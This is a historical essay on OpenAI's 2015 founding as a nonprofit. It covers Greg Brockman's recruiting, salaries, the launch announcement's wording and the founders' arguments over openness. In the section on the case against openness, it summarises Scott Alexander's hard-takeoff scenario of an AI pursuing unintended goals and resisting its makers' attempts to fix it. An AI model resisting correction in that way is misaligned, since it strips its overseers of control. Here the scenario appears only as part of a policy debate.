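# Greg Brockman and the 2015 founding of OpenAI as an open nonprofit lab

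## How did Greg Brockman go from Stripe to recruiting OpenAI's founding team?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, which had no shareholders and had to spend its money on a stated public purpose. Its founders said they would publish their research and share their patents. Greg Brockman, an engineer from the payments company Stripe, was the lab's first chief technology officer and did much of the early hiring. He is now OpenAI's president. In 2026 he testified in federal court in Oakland, where Elon Musk, a co-founder and the main early donor, claimed that Brockman and Sam Altman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission.

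In 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in startups in batches and takes a small share of each. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a research scientist at Google, was the only AI researcher among the four. He had helped build AlexNet, a program that, according to Fortune (2025), identified objects more accurately than any machine before it.

AlexNet was a product of deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing the rules by hand. On Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe's co-founder John Collison, Brockman recalled that in 2012 AlexNet beat some forty years of handcrafted methods for recognising images. It was easy to say that the approach would never work for machine translation, but in 2014 it did. He kept seeing "deep learning for X" headlines on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers, and had no idea what the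 phrase meant. He knew roughly one person in the field and asked for introductions, which kept leading him back to his smartest friends from college.

Google had a head start because it owned DeepMind, a London lab with the same ambitions. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that almost nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of founders' emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's posts.

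Musk's worry was more personal. Brockman testified that Musk did not want DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to become the "Dictator of AGI", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly everything they do. In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. That timeline proved much too short. Everything the founders wrote about DeepMind was also a rival's view, but they hired as though the threat was real and close.

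### Why he left Stripe

Brockman left Harvard for MIT, then left MIT to join Stripe in 2010. Programming was only part of his job there. In *#define CTO*, a post from his Stripe years, he described how he drifted into running the recruiting program, writing cultural guides and helping new people settle in. He tried holding one-to-one meetings with every engineer, scheduled them all on Tuesdays, and needed about a week to recover.

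To fix this, Brockman hired a vice president of engineering, Marc Hedlund, after four days of back-to-back interviews with everyone on the team. Brockman also called Hedlund's former colleagues, including some Hedlund had not offered as references. Once Hedlund arrived, Brockman realized that the role he had created for himself was almost the same as the one he had just given Hedlund. He asked roughly 20 CTOs and heads of engineering what they did all day, found only one who really worked as chief architect, and eventually went back to writing code on a team.

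That history matters because Brockman had made himself replaceable at Stripe and had spent years learning how to recruit people.

Brockman announced his departure from Stripe on 6 May 2015. In *Leaving Stripe*, he explained that he had helped the company grow from four people to nearly 250 and felt he had learned most of what he could learn there about starting a company. About six months earlier, he had reached a position where he could pick any role he liked, and he thought the chance to leave wouldn't last. He was "yearning to create something" of his own but had not decided what to build.

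The post does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a line near the end, where Brockman looks forward to exploring ideas he had been thinking about for as long as he had been programming. *My path to OpenAI*, a later post, suggests that AI was one of them. In it, he explains that he began programming seriously in a gap year after high school, when he read Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* and tried to write a chatbot. It could talk about the weather very convincingly, but he could find no technique that would take it further, so he shelved it.

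Eleven years after leaving Stripe, he gave a fuller version in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). He had been struck by the less famous part of Turing's 1950 paper. Turing argued that nobody could write down all the rules for passing his test, in which a machine must convince a human in conversation that it is human too. He suggested building a "child machine" that a teacher trains with rewards and punishments. This was a strange and exciting idea for a programmer, who normally has to understand a solution before coding it. When Brockman asked his professors at Harvard about doing AI research, they showed him hand-built systems for parsing sentences, and he concluded that this was not what Turing had been talking about.

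In the interview, Brockman also gave a motive that the 2015 post omits. He said that by 2015 he was spending a lot of time on AI safety, that he ran a weekly reading group about it at Stripe, and that helping AI go even slightly better would be the best use of his career.

Brockman's 2015 and 2026 accounts don't conflict. In both, he said he had reached a milestone at Stripe and wanted to start a company, and in 2026 he added that the alternative was to become a manager. The older post about Turing and the chatbot supports his claim of a long interest in AI. The safety motive is less certain, because he described it as president of an AI company, a few months after a trial over whether he had kept faith with a charitable mission, and he had every reason to remember the reading group fondly. The group probably existed, but it's harder to say whether it mattered as much to him in May 2015 as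 founding something did, and his own words from that week suggest it didn't.

As Brockman was about to leave Stripe, its chief executive, Patrick Collison, suggested he talk to Altman, half hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Collison had introduced the two a couple of years earlier. Brockman told Stratechery that Altman saw within three minutes that he had made up his mind, and asked what he wanted to do next. Brockman said he wanted to do something in AI, which Altman was also thinking about.

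If Brockman has the order right, this conversation came before Altman emailed Musk on 25 May, a little over two weeks after Brockman's last day at Stripe on 8 May. Altman would already have had a possible partner when he asked Musk whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He didn't mention Brockman in that email or on 24 June, when he proposed a starting group of seven to ten people, offered them a spare building in Mountain View, and said that "at some point" they would find someone to run the team. Musk agreed to all of it.

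Brockman doesn't seem to have regarded the matter as settled either. His summer was fairly open, and an AI lab was one possibility. The posts that follow *Leaving Stripe* on his blog are about other things. He wrote about the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers that he had always wanted to attend and now had time for. He also joined the board of Stellar, a nonprofit that makes open-source software for digital currency. Stripe had helped launch Stellar, and he was already advising it.

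### The dinner and the offsite

The plan became a group project over a dinner that Brockman dates to August 2015 in *#define CTO OpenAI*. Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and a handful of others attended. Brockman wrote that everyone had arrived with their own ideas, but Musk and Altman had a clear vision of building safe AI in a project dedicated to benefiting humanity. He wanted to contribute however he could.

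August is a reasonable guess for the dinner Brockman remembers, but it rests on one participant's memory. The emails can't confirm the month because the compilation skips from 24 June to 20 November. Altman has said he got Sutskever interested when he "stalked" him at a conference, caught him in a hallway and made his pitch, and the two agreed to have dinner. Fortune gives no date for that dinner, which may or may not be the one Brockman remembers.

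After the dinner, Brockman and Altman began "rallying a team". They lacked what Brockman called an AI technical visionary, and neither of them could fill that role. Brockman was a strong engineer with no standing in machine learning; he later admitted that he spent OpenAI's first three years dreaming of becoming an expert in it and making little progress. Sutskever had the research record to fill the role, and by 20 November Altman was proposing that Sutskever join him and Musk on the board. But Sutskever still worked at Google and did not give a final answer for another three weeks.

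Meanwhile the prospective team went to Napa, the wine region north of San Francisco. According to Summify, which publishes machine-written podcast summaries, Brockman organised the trip before anyone had a formal offer. That is weak evidence, but the order fits the emails, in which Brockman described the first batch of official offers on 22 November. The offsite therefore probably took place that month or a little earlier.

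Brockman considers the offsite very important. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the page for a podcast interview with him, credits it with a three-step technical plan that OpenAI has followed for a decade.

That three-step account deserves some suspicion, since almost any research programme looks continuous when described that way. In emails a few months later, the founders sounded much less certain. On 19 February 2016 Musk told the others he was surprised that AI researchers were taking so long to "figure out concepts", and suggested linking up a large number of deep networks. Sutskever replied that AI also needed unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task for another) and what he called lifetime learning, and that the field was still doing badly with language. He thought a conventionally significant result was achievable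 within six to nine months, but he offered only "a not unreasonable plan" for a field-altering one.

Sutskever also wrote that the missing ingredient was key ideas, which come from top people, and that massive computer clusters help but matter less. Brockman told Cheeky Pint that OpenAI did not set out to prove that bigger computers make better AI. He said the team noticed it, mostly while training a program to play the video game Dota 2, when performance doubled each time they doubled the processors. OpenAI also wrote, in its account of the founders' emails, that it discovered in 2017 how much more computing power it would need. So whatever the team wrote down in Napa did not include a proper estimate of the computing power that later dominated OpenAI's spending. In 2015 the founders believed that talent would decide the outcome, and they recruited accordingly.

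### The offers

On 22 November 2015 Brockman sent Musk the offer letter he had been using. It offered a job at YC Research, YC's new research arm, for $175,000 a year, the same salary for everyone. A separate letter added 0.25% of each YC batch for which the recruit was present, nominally as payment for advising YC. Benefits included health insurance, parental leave, help with visas, and unlimited vacation, with four weeks recommended. Brockman apologised to recruits in advance for any bumpiness, as he hadn't done this before.

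The YC stake was Altman's idea. In June he had argued that researchers should have a large financial upside unconnected to what they built, so that money would not bias their judgement about the technology. Musk had agreed then, but on 20 November he objected that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Two days later he asked Brockman to offer a cash bonus by default and let people swap it for stock in YC or possibly SpaceX.

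Altman has a decent argument, since someone whose wealth depends on a few hundred unrelated startups has less reason to rush out a dangerous product. Musk's complaint is also reasonable, because that person has less reason to care whether the lab succeeds and will notice that the investor, not the employer, pays the bonus.

On 21 February 2016, during the first round of hiring after the launch, Brockman gave Musk figures comparing the offers with what these people could get elsewhere. He referred to two of them, John and Wojciech, only by first name, but it isn't hard to tell who they are.

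| Who | Where | Pay or offer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | DeepMind | $250,000 in total; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook's AI lab | about $1.25 million, offered verbally, with no letter |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook | $800,000, much of it in stock he was still earning |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed recruits | Apple | $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top |
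| OpenAI's founding team | OpenAI | $275,000 (after a raise) and 0.25% of YC stock |
| OpenAI's later hires | OpenAI | $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, in cash or stock |

Zaremba's figure seems to show the greatest sacrifice, but it is also the least certain because Facebook never put it in writing. Tulloch and Goodfellow were still deciding in February and had not yet given anything up, so their pay shows only what OpenAI had to compete with.

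Schulman sacrificed little or nothing. He was about to finish his doctorate at Berkeley, as Manke notes in an interview with him for the university, and OpenAI's cash salary after the raise was higher than DeepMind's whole package. The YC stock also narrows the gap for the others. Brockman estimated that 0.12% of YC was worth $125,000 at the time and perhaps $750,000 when it could be sold eight years later, a steep discount of 20% for each year of waiting. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the founding team's 0.25% was worth about $260,000 by the same calculation, which brings the full package to roughly $535,000 a year. He warned that the stock was hard to value. Still, the pay was low only compared with what the best-paid people at Google and Facebook earned.

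### Launch day

Near the end, Altman feared the hiring would fail. At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, he told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" the next day to everyone at OpenAI. DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, the field's big annual conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year immediately.

Musk wrote back to ask whether Sutskever had given a solid yes, and offered to phone anyone who was wavering. At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever was "committed committed" and had just given his word. The announcement was due at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time that day. If the email timestamps are also in Pacific time, OpenAI secured its research director about an hour and a quarter before the scheduled announcement.

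The day after the launch, everyone on the founding team got a $100,000 raise, the bottom of Altman's range. Brockman later explained to Musk that, in return, the founders asked each person to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers and trust the lab to take care of them. The arrangement was clever because a recruit who had accepted an unrequested 57% raise on those terms would find it awkward to seek other offers soon afterward.

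It is unclear whether DeepMind ever made the massive counteroffers, which Altman was reporting as a rumour. The only DeepMind figure in the list Brockman emailed in February is $250,000 for Schulman, which is not massive by comparison with the rumour. Google, DeepMind's owner, certainly fought for Sutskever, since Brockman worried in the same email about what would happen if it offered Goodfellow "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

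That afternoon Musk sent congratulations to eight people: Sutskever, Brockman, Pamela Vagata, Vicki Cheung, Diederik Kingma, Andrej Karpathy, Schulman and Trevor Blackwell. The list is incomplete, since it omits Zaremba, but its size is about what Altman had described in June. Musk told them recruiting was their most important job, and recommended looking for brilliant people who hadn't yet finished their degrees, to get them before their breakthroughs.

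### Who did what

On the day of the launch, Fortune (2015) listed Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. Those titles don't reflect how the work had been divided over the previous six months.

Altman had the idea for the lab, or at least proposed it to Musk. He pursued Sutskever, provided YC as the first employer, suggested the nonprofit form and pushed for the raise. Sutskever's main contribution before the launch was agreeing to join, which mattered a great deal because the lab had no technical leader without him.

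Musk brought money and his name. Altman had told him in June that even public support without any time commitment would help recruiting. Years later, Altman still called Musk a "talent magnet" for the early lab (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*). The compliment is believable because the two men were competitors by then.

Brockman did the daily work of hiring people who were interested in joining. He wrote to recruits, answered their questions about visas and tracked their rival offers. He drafted the launch announcement with Altman and Sutskever. He also raised money. *Greg Brockman is talking about the earliest days of OpenAI*, an update in The Verge's coverage of the 2026 trial, reports that Musk's side produced an email in which Brockman asked Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, for a donation and said he was giving $100,000 himself. Newsday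 (2026) reported from the same trial that he never gave the money and that his stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion.

Musk did not always think much of Brockman. On 8 December, three days before the launch, he complained to Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent and that he was "not sure Greg totally gets that". The complaint was unfair, because Brockman had told Musk on 22 November that the message mostly needed to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk had answered that the post should aim more at the general public, with a separate version for recruiting.

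Brockman didn't have the final say on pay. In his February email he told Musk that he didn't yet feel comfortable making pay decisions on his own. He asked whether to hold firm with Tulloch, who was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and how flexible to be with Goodfellow, who wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. He also asked about intern pay, because OpenAI paid $9,000 a month while Facebook paid the same and added free housing, and he thought he might have lost a candidate over it. Musk replied just after midnight that they should go higher and do whatever it took, because otherwise DeepMind would whip them. Brockman acknowledged the message twelve minutes later.

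## What did the December 2015 announcement promise?

Brockman drafted the launch post, "Introducing OpenAI", while he was hiring, and it went online on 11 December 2015 under his name, Sutskever's and OpenAI's. Most of its about 500 words describe the state of AI or introduce the people involved, and perhaps half a dozen phrases commit the lab to anything. Some of those commitments are much firmer than others, and from the first day people read them as stronger than they are.

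*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the full text that day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The copy now on OpenAI's site differs from Conn's in one important phrase.

### The commitments

The promise about patents is the firmest because it uses a plain "will": "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". But "if any" means the lab could file no patents and keep its inventions secret without breaking its word. Brockman and Sutskever also didn't give any terms for sharing. It might mean a free licence for everyone. The journalist Steven Levy took it that way, describing the patents as royalty-free in his introduction to a launch-day interview with Musk and Altman, which the blog pbokelly (2015) quoted.

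OpenAI also promised to "freely collaborate with others across many institutions", but this is so vague that it's hard to imagine what would break it.

The commitment on publishing is weaker. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, but they could still keep a result private. The announcement sets no deadline, and its list of what to publish omits training data and trained models. It also does not rule out managers holding back an individual paper.

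Reporters described a much broader promise than the announcement post made. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, that any advances would be publicly available, and Levy wrote that the lab vowed to make its results public. Their accounts had some basis, because Altman, who had helped draft the post, went further in an interview and told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

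OpenAI's stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This didn't forbid revenue, since a lab can earn money without needing to. OpenAI also aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". The second half was automatically true while OpenAI remained a nonprofit, because nonprofits have no shareholders.

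Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI "is" a nonprofit but did not promise that it would remain one. That is the largest gap in the announcement, though it probably didn't look like one in 2015, when an ordinary reader would have assumed that a lab advertising its nonprofit status meant to keep it.

They also wrote that they "expect to work with companies to research and deploy new technologies". This forecast leaves open who would pay whom, whether one company could get exclusive rights, and whether OpenAI might sell products itself. It offers some justification for OpenAI's later deals with companies, but none for OpenAI creating a company of its own.

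### Risk and timing

The announcement gave no date for human-level AI, which OpenAI later called AGI, because the field had surprised people in both directions. Early researchers thought that solving chess would lead to the algorithms behind human intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves. Then deep learning, which researchers had explored for decades, suddenly began to produce outstanding results on images, speech and translation.

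The announcement said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". When human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading lab that "can prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", and the founders were "hoping to grow OpenAI into such an institution". The most ambitious idea in the post was therefore a hope that OpenAI would be able to put others first, not a promise that it would.

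The argument also depends on the lab being a leading one, since restraint by a lab far behind the others would change very little. In *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman had told Musk that entering the field as a neutral group was the best way to "bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution".

The post contains no procedure for any of this, although the founders had discussed one. On 20 November, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The bylaws attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, have headings for quorums, telephone meetings and the purpose of grants, but none for the release of technology. A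 clause on it could still appear under a more general heading.

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a long blog essay published six days after the launch, complained that OpenAI's strategy skipped over whether anyone could control a very capable AI. The objection mostly holds, because the announcement contained nothing about how to build such a system correctly, but it was a little unfair, since the announcement did include the words "built or used".

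### The drafts and the billion dollars

Brockman sent Musk a link to an early draft on 22 November, before the lab had its name. He wrote that he didn't want to pull any punches, would be comfortable with a stronger message, and wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". The archive preserves only the link, so there is no way to tell how strong his own wording was.

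Musk answered about an hour and a half later. He wanted to win over the general public and asked for a text that centred less on YC. He also said the lab needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending, and proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he added. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

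The $1 billion figure was originally meant to address how the lab would look beside its rivals, and Musk privately guaranteed it. In the post, Brockman and Sutskever named nine funders, including Brockman himself, and wrote that "in total, these funders have committed $1 billion". They did not mention the guarantee or break down the total, but they said they expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the money in the next few years. Higginbotham repeated this caveat but wrote of "the $1 billion donated", implying that the funders had already handed over the money.

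The December 2015 post attributes the $1 billion commitment to the nine funders together. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* says OpenAI announced in 2015 that Musk had committed to giving as much as $1 billion, but the post doesn't say this, and his personal pledge appears only in his email. The article also reports that a lawyer cross-examining Musk at the 2026 trial said he had never contributed a billion dollars. He ultimately gave at least $38 million, according to Fortune (2026).

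The released emails give thin support for telling the public that a billion dollars was "committed." Musk had made his offer in one line of an email, and he could certainly afford it. Other funders may have made firm pledges by then, but the released emails don't show any.

On the morning of 8 December, Musk and Altman rewrote the announcement's opening in two emails about an hour apart. It changed again before publication.

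| Subject | Musk's draft | Altman's draft | Published on 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" | the same | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| Spreading AI | "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" | "disseminating AI technology as broadly as possible" | "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
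| Concentration of power | "not overly concentrated" | "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" | nothing |
| Warning to recruits | "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" | the same | "the work is difficult" |

The change in the second row is the biggest. Musk had made spreading the technology the "underlying philosophy of our company", something OpenAI itself would do. The published version states only a belief that AI should be widely distributed, without specifying who should distribute it, and adds safety as a limit. The direct warning against concentrated power also disappeared, although fear of that concentration had brought Musk into the project. The emails skip from 8 December to launch day, so it's unclear which of the founders made these last edits.

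### Why a nonprofit

The nonprofit was Altman's idea. In his first email about the project, on 25 May, he suggested that the technology could be set up so that it "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get startup-like pay if it worked. In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology. Five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By 20 November the plan was for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI, whose board would later elect two outsiders.

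Musk replied the same day that the lab should be independent of YC and that the structure didn't "seem optimal". He thought "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

OpenAI has emphasized that sentence. Its 2024 post about the lawsuit, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, lists the founding as something "which Elon questioned" and explains that the others felt a nonprofit was the right path at the time. The email is real, and it is awkward for Musk, who later sued over the betrayal of a charity. But it is weak evidence for the claim in the post's title, which rests much more on the negotiations of 2017. Musk's stated worry in November 2015 was the mixture of YC stock and a nonprofit salary, and his alternative still included a nonprofit. Eighteen days later he wrote "non-profit" into the first line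 of the announcement. The same post reproduces a July 2017 text message in which Brockman reported Musk's view that a nonprofit was "def the right one early on".

No released email shows how Altman and Musk settled the question. The lab was a nonprofit, as Altman had wanted, and independent, as Musk had wanted. The announcement mentioned YC Research only as a donor.

The certificate of incorporation that created OpenAI, Inc. under Delaware law was filed on 8 December, the day of the rewriting. The corporation's stated purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing means releasing code for anyone to use and modify, and the term never occurs in the announcement. The certificate is therefore more specific than the announcement about the kind of sharing intended,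 but "will seek" and "when applicable" leave the directors a lot of discretion. It has no test for when open-sourcing applies, and it doesn't mention patents.

The certificate is far stricter about money than the post. The corporation has no stock and does not exist for anyone's private gain. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes, and if it closes, any remaining assets must go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government. These terms don't prevent a nonprofit from owning a company, but nobody could simply take the assets for themselves.

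The bylaws gave the directors a vote on any amendment to the certificate, which gave the announcement legal force. The 2017 registration form lists four directors and officers, including Musk and Altman but not Brockman or Sutskever, so the two men who had signed the announcement had no vote on amendments at that point.

OpenAI made its broadest written promise of openness to the IRS in 2016, when it was seeking tax-exempt status. It said it would regularly release its results and share its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. The two statements are compatible, since an owner can license code to everyone for free, but an owner can also decide not to release the next version.

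### The missing word

According to Conn's copy of the announcement, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In June 2026, the version on OpenAI's site (OpenAI, 2015) read "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The page still had its original date and no note of an edit.

OpenAI probably shortened the wording within a week of the launch. On 12 December, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* quoted the longer version, citing OpenAI's website. AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) had the same words that day. By 17 December, Slate Star Codex was quoting the shorter version.

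Two other copies complicate this. Future Timeline (2015) still had the longer wording on 16 December, though it may have copied it from an earlier report. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) is dated the day of the launch but has the shorter wording. Its writer joined text from separate paragraphs to make the quotation and might have trimmed it, but trimming alone would have left "as is possible". The exact day of the change remains unknown, since two versions may have been circulating on the first day or the Library may have updated its article later.

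The reason for the edit is also unknown. Nobody mentions it in the released emails from that month. An editor might have shortened "as is possible safely" because it is clumsy English. The cut also restored "as possible", the wording in both 8 December drafts. Someone may equally have disliked the qualification, but there's no evidence for that.

Removing "safely" meant that a lab that wanted to hold back AI too dangerous to spread had to rely on the broader goal of benefiting humanity, because the sentence itself no longer provided for this. In a separate, much later edit, OpenAI removed the last reference to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form, Fortune (2026) reported.

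By 20 June 2016, OpenAI was mentioning safety in public again. OpenAI (2016) described its mission as building "safe AI" and ensuring that "AI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The shift from distributing AI, as the founders had wanted in December, to distributing its benefits is a bigger change than the lost adverb, because a lab can share the benefits without letting anyone else have the technology.

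## What did the founders mean by "open", in public and in private?

At the launch, Musk and Altman talked about openness mostly as giving away the lab's research. By the end of January 2016, Sutskever had told them privately that the "Open" in OpenAI meant everyone would share in the results, even if the lab kept the research to itself. Brockman had also told Reddit users by then that publishing was a tactic the lab might change.

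### The case for giving AI away

Musk and Altman, not Brockman, gave the fullest early statement of the argument, in their launch-day interview with Steven Levy. Slate Star Codex quoted the interview at length.

Musk told Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a few, and "we think probably many is good". He liked the idea even more if AI could be an extension of each person's will. Someone with such an AI could do more of what they already wanted, and if nearly everyone had one, no single company could use AI to rule over the rest.

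Levy asked whether this would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that "quite a bit". Altman replied that humanity copes with bad people because most people are good and can act together. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, with nothing to counteract it if it went wrong.

Altman didn't mention that the agents need roughly equal abilities, a condition Brockman later included, because a thousand weak AIs can't do much about a strong one. Publishing is supposed to help keep their abilities close, because a lab that shares its methods makes it harder for anyone to get far ahead.

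Publishing also helps with hiring. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, pointed out that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations. He thought this mattered most to top young researchers, the people Musk had told the team to look for. But easier hiring benefits the lab rather than the world, and it gives the lab a reason to be open only while it needs recruits who care about publishing.

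### The case against

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, accepted that sharing would work well if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. In his essay of 17 December 2015, he examined what could happen if it did not. AI might go from far below human ability to far above it within weeks, which he called a "hard takeoff". It might also pursue a goal its makers never intended and resist their attempts to fix it.

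Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't test his. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. If Dr. Good publishes his work, he loses that lead, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless with enough computers, can download the plans and switch on the AI while Dr. Good is still testing.

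He also thought the founders had exaggerated the danger of one company gaining too much power through AI. He argued that governments break up monopolies and would notice a company becoming dangerously powerful. An AI could get past them only by improving too fast for them to react, and in that case giving out copies of it would not help either.

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* answered him by arguing against a hard takeoff. It said that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that a machine has to interact with the world to gain knowledge, which limits how fast it can improve. It also argued that early human-level systems would be hard to hide, so governments could find and stop secret ones if the public demanded it. The first point is a serious reply, but the second is weaker because Dr. Amoral has no need to work in secret if anyone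 can use the code freely.

Bostrom's objection applies to any close race, even without a hard takeoff. Suppose a lab has a working AI but needs another six months to make it safe. A lab that is a year ahead can take the six months, but a lab that is one month ahead loses its lead by waiting. The same problem arises if the safe design runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Openness makes races closer, because labs with the same algorithms differ only in their computers and data.

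One of his footnotes models this. If each researcher comes up with a given idea at a rate of *r* per year, one person working alone has a chance *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*) of finding it within *y* years, and a team of *n* has a chance *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If an AI needs *k* such ideas and nobody shares, the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to build it as the person working alone.

Suppose a team of ten competes with one person for one year, and each person would take ten years on average to find a given idea. The team is about 6.6 times as likely to find one idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five such ideas. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, the team's advantage falls back to 6.6. Openness therefore suited a lab of about ten people competing with Google, and it would suit a small reckless group just as well.

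Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep a bad one in check. If labs build on the same published code, their systems may all have the same flaw. He noted that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

In his paper, he still considered openness mostly good in the near term, and he thought sharing safety methods was probably good in the long term too. He also thought openness made it less likely that a small group would monopolise AI. That August, Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many had good reason to fear concentrated power. The founders' position was respectable, but much less settled than Altman had made it sound.

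### Sutskever's reply

Alexander's essay reached the founders on 2 January 2016. Someone whose name is redacted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* emailed Musk a link to it, told him that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make things more dangerous, and asked for his counterarguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

Sutskever replied 48 minutes later and offered no counterargument. He fairly summarised the objection that, if there is a hard takeoff and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything right in the short and possibly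 the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

Five minutes later, Musk replied "Yup". The released emails contain no answer from Altman or Brockman.

This only partly answers Alexander. It works if the lab can tell that powerful AI is near and stop publishing in time, but a hard takeoff is dangerous because it gives so little warning. It also doesn't deal with Bostrom's problem, because a lab that publishes until late in the race will have rivals close behind when it stops.

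The only reason Sutskever gave for sharing research was recruitment. He didn't mention the public arguments about AI extending people's wills or many AIs checking a bad one. The omission may not mean much, since he was writing a quick email on a Saturday morning and may have taken those arguments for granted. Still, his reason was colder than any Musk and Altman had given Levy. The public didn't see the email until OpenAI released it eight years later, in March 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted the passage on his blog on 6 March.

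### The Reddit session

The research team took questions on Reddit on a Saturday that January, at most four weeks after Sutskever's email. Futurism published some of the answers. One user asked what OpenAI would do if openness and safety conflicted.

Brockman answered that only the mission of benefiting humanity was immutable, and "everything else is a tactic that helps us achieve that goal". He said the best tactic for now was to be quite open by publishing, open-sourcing code and working with universities and companies. The lab would change tactics as needed and be transparent about it, "unless doing so seems itself unsafe!" He said safety would come first in an irreconcilable conflict.

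Within weeks of the launch, Brockman, the chief technology officer, also publicly described an exception that had nothing to do with danger. He could imagine an important collaboration in which OpenAI had to write proprietary code for a company, but only very rarely and only for exceptional benefit outside that company.

In the same session Sutskever said much of what he had written privately. He said the "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that if the lab ever discovered something that made it easy to build malicious systems, it would be "extremely thoughtful" about how to distribute the result. He also said OpenAI would build an ethics committee, which so far consisted of Musk and Altman.

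But in the email he expected OpenAI to become less open as the technology advanced, while on Reddit he made this conditional on a dangerous discovery that might never come.

When a user asked how research could stay open if it relied on companies' private data, Wojciech Zaremba said the lab would mostly use public datasets. Otherwise, he said, it would try to persuade the company to release an anonymised version of its data, or would use less of it.

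### The answers for Wired

At 12:53 a.m. on 21 March 2016, Brockman emailed Musk about an article Wired was preparing. The magazine had interviewed him, and its fact checker had sent him questions. He wanted to make sure that two of his answers matched what Musk would say.

The fact checker had asked whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman proposed replying that the lab would always do whatever was most likely to benefit the world. In the short term, he wrote, that meant giving the research away, but later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". In all cases, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits of all of our research", so that they went to the world rather than to any one institution.

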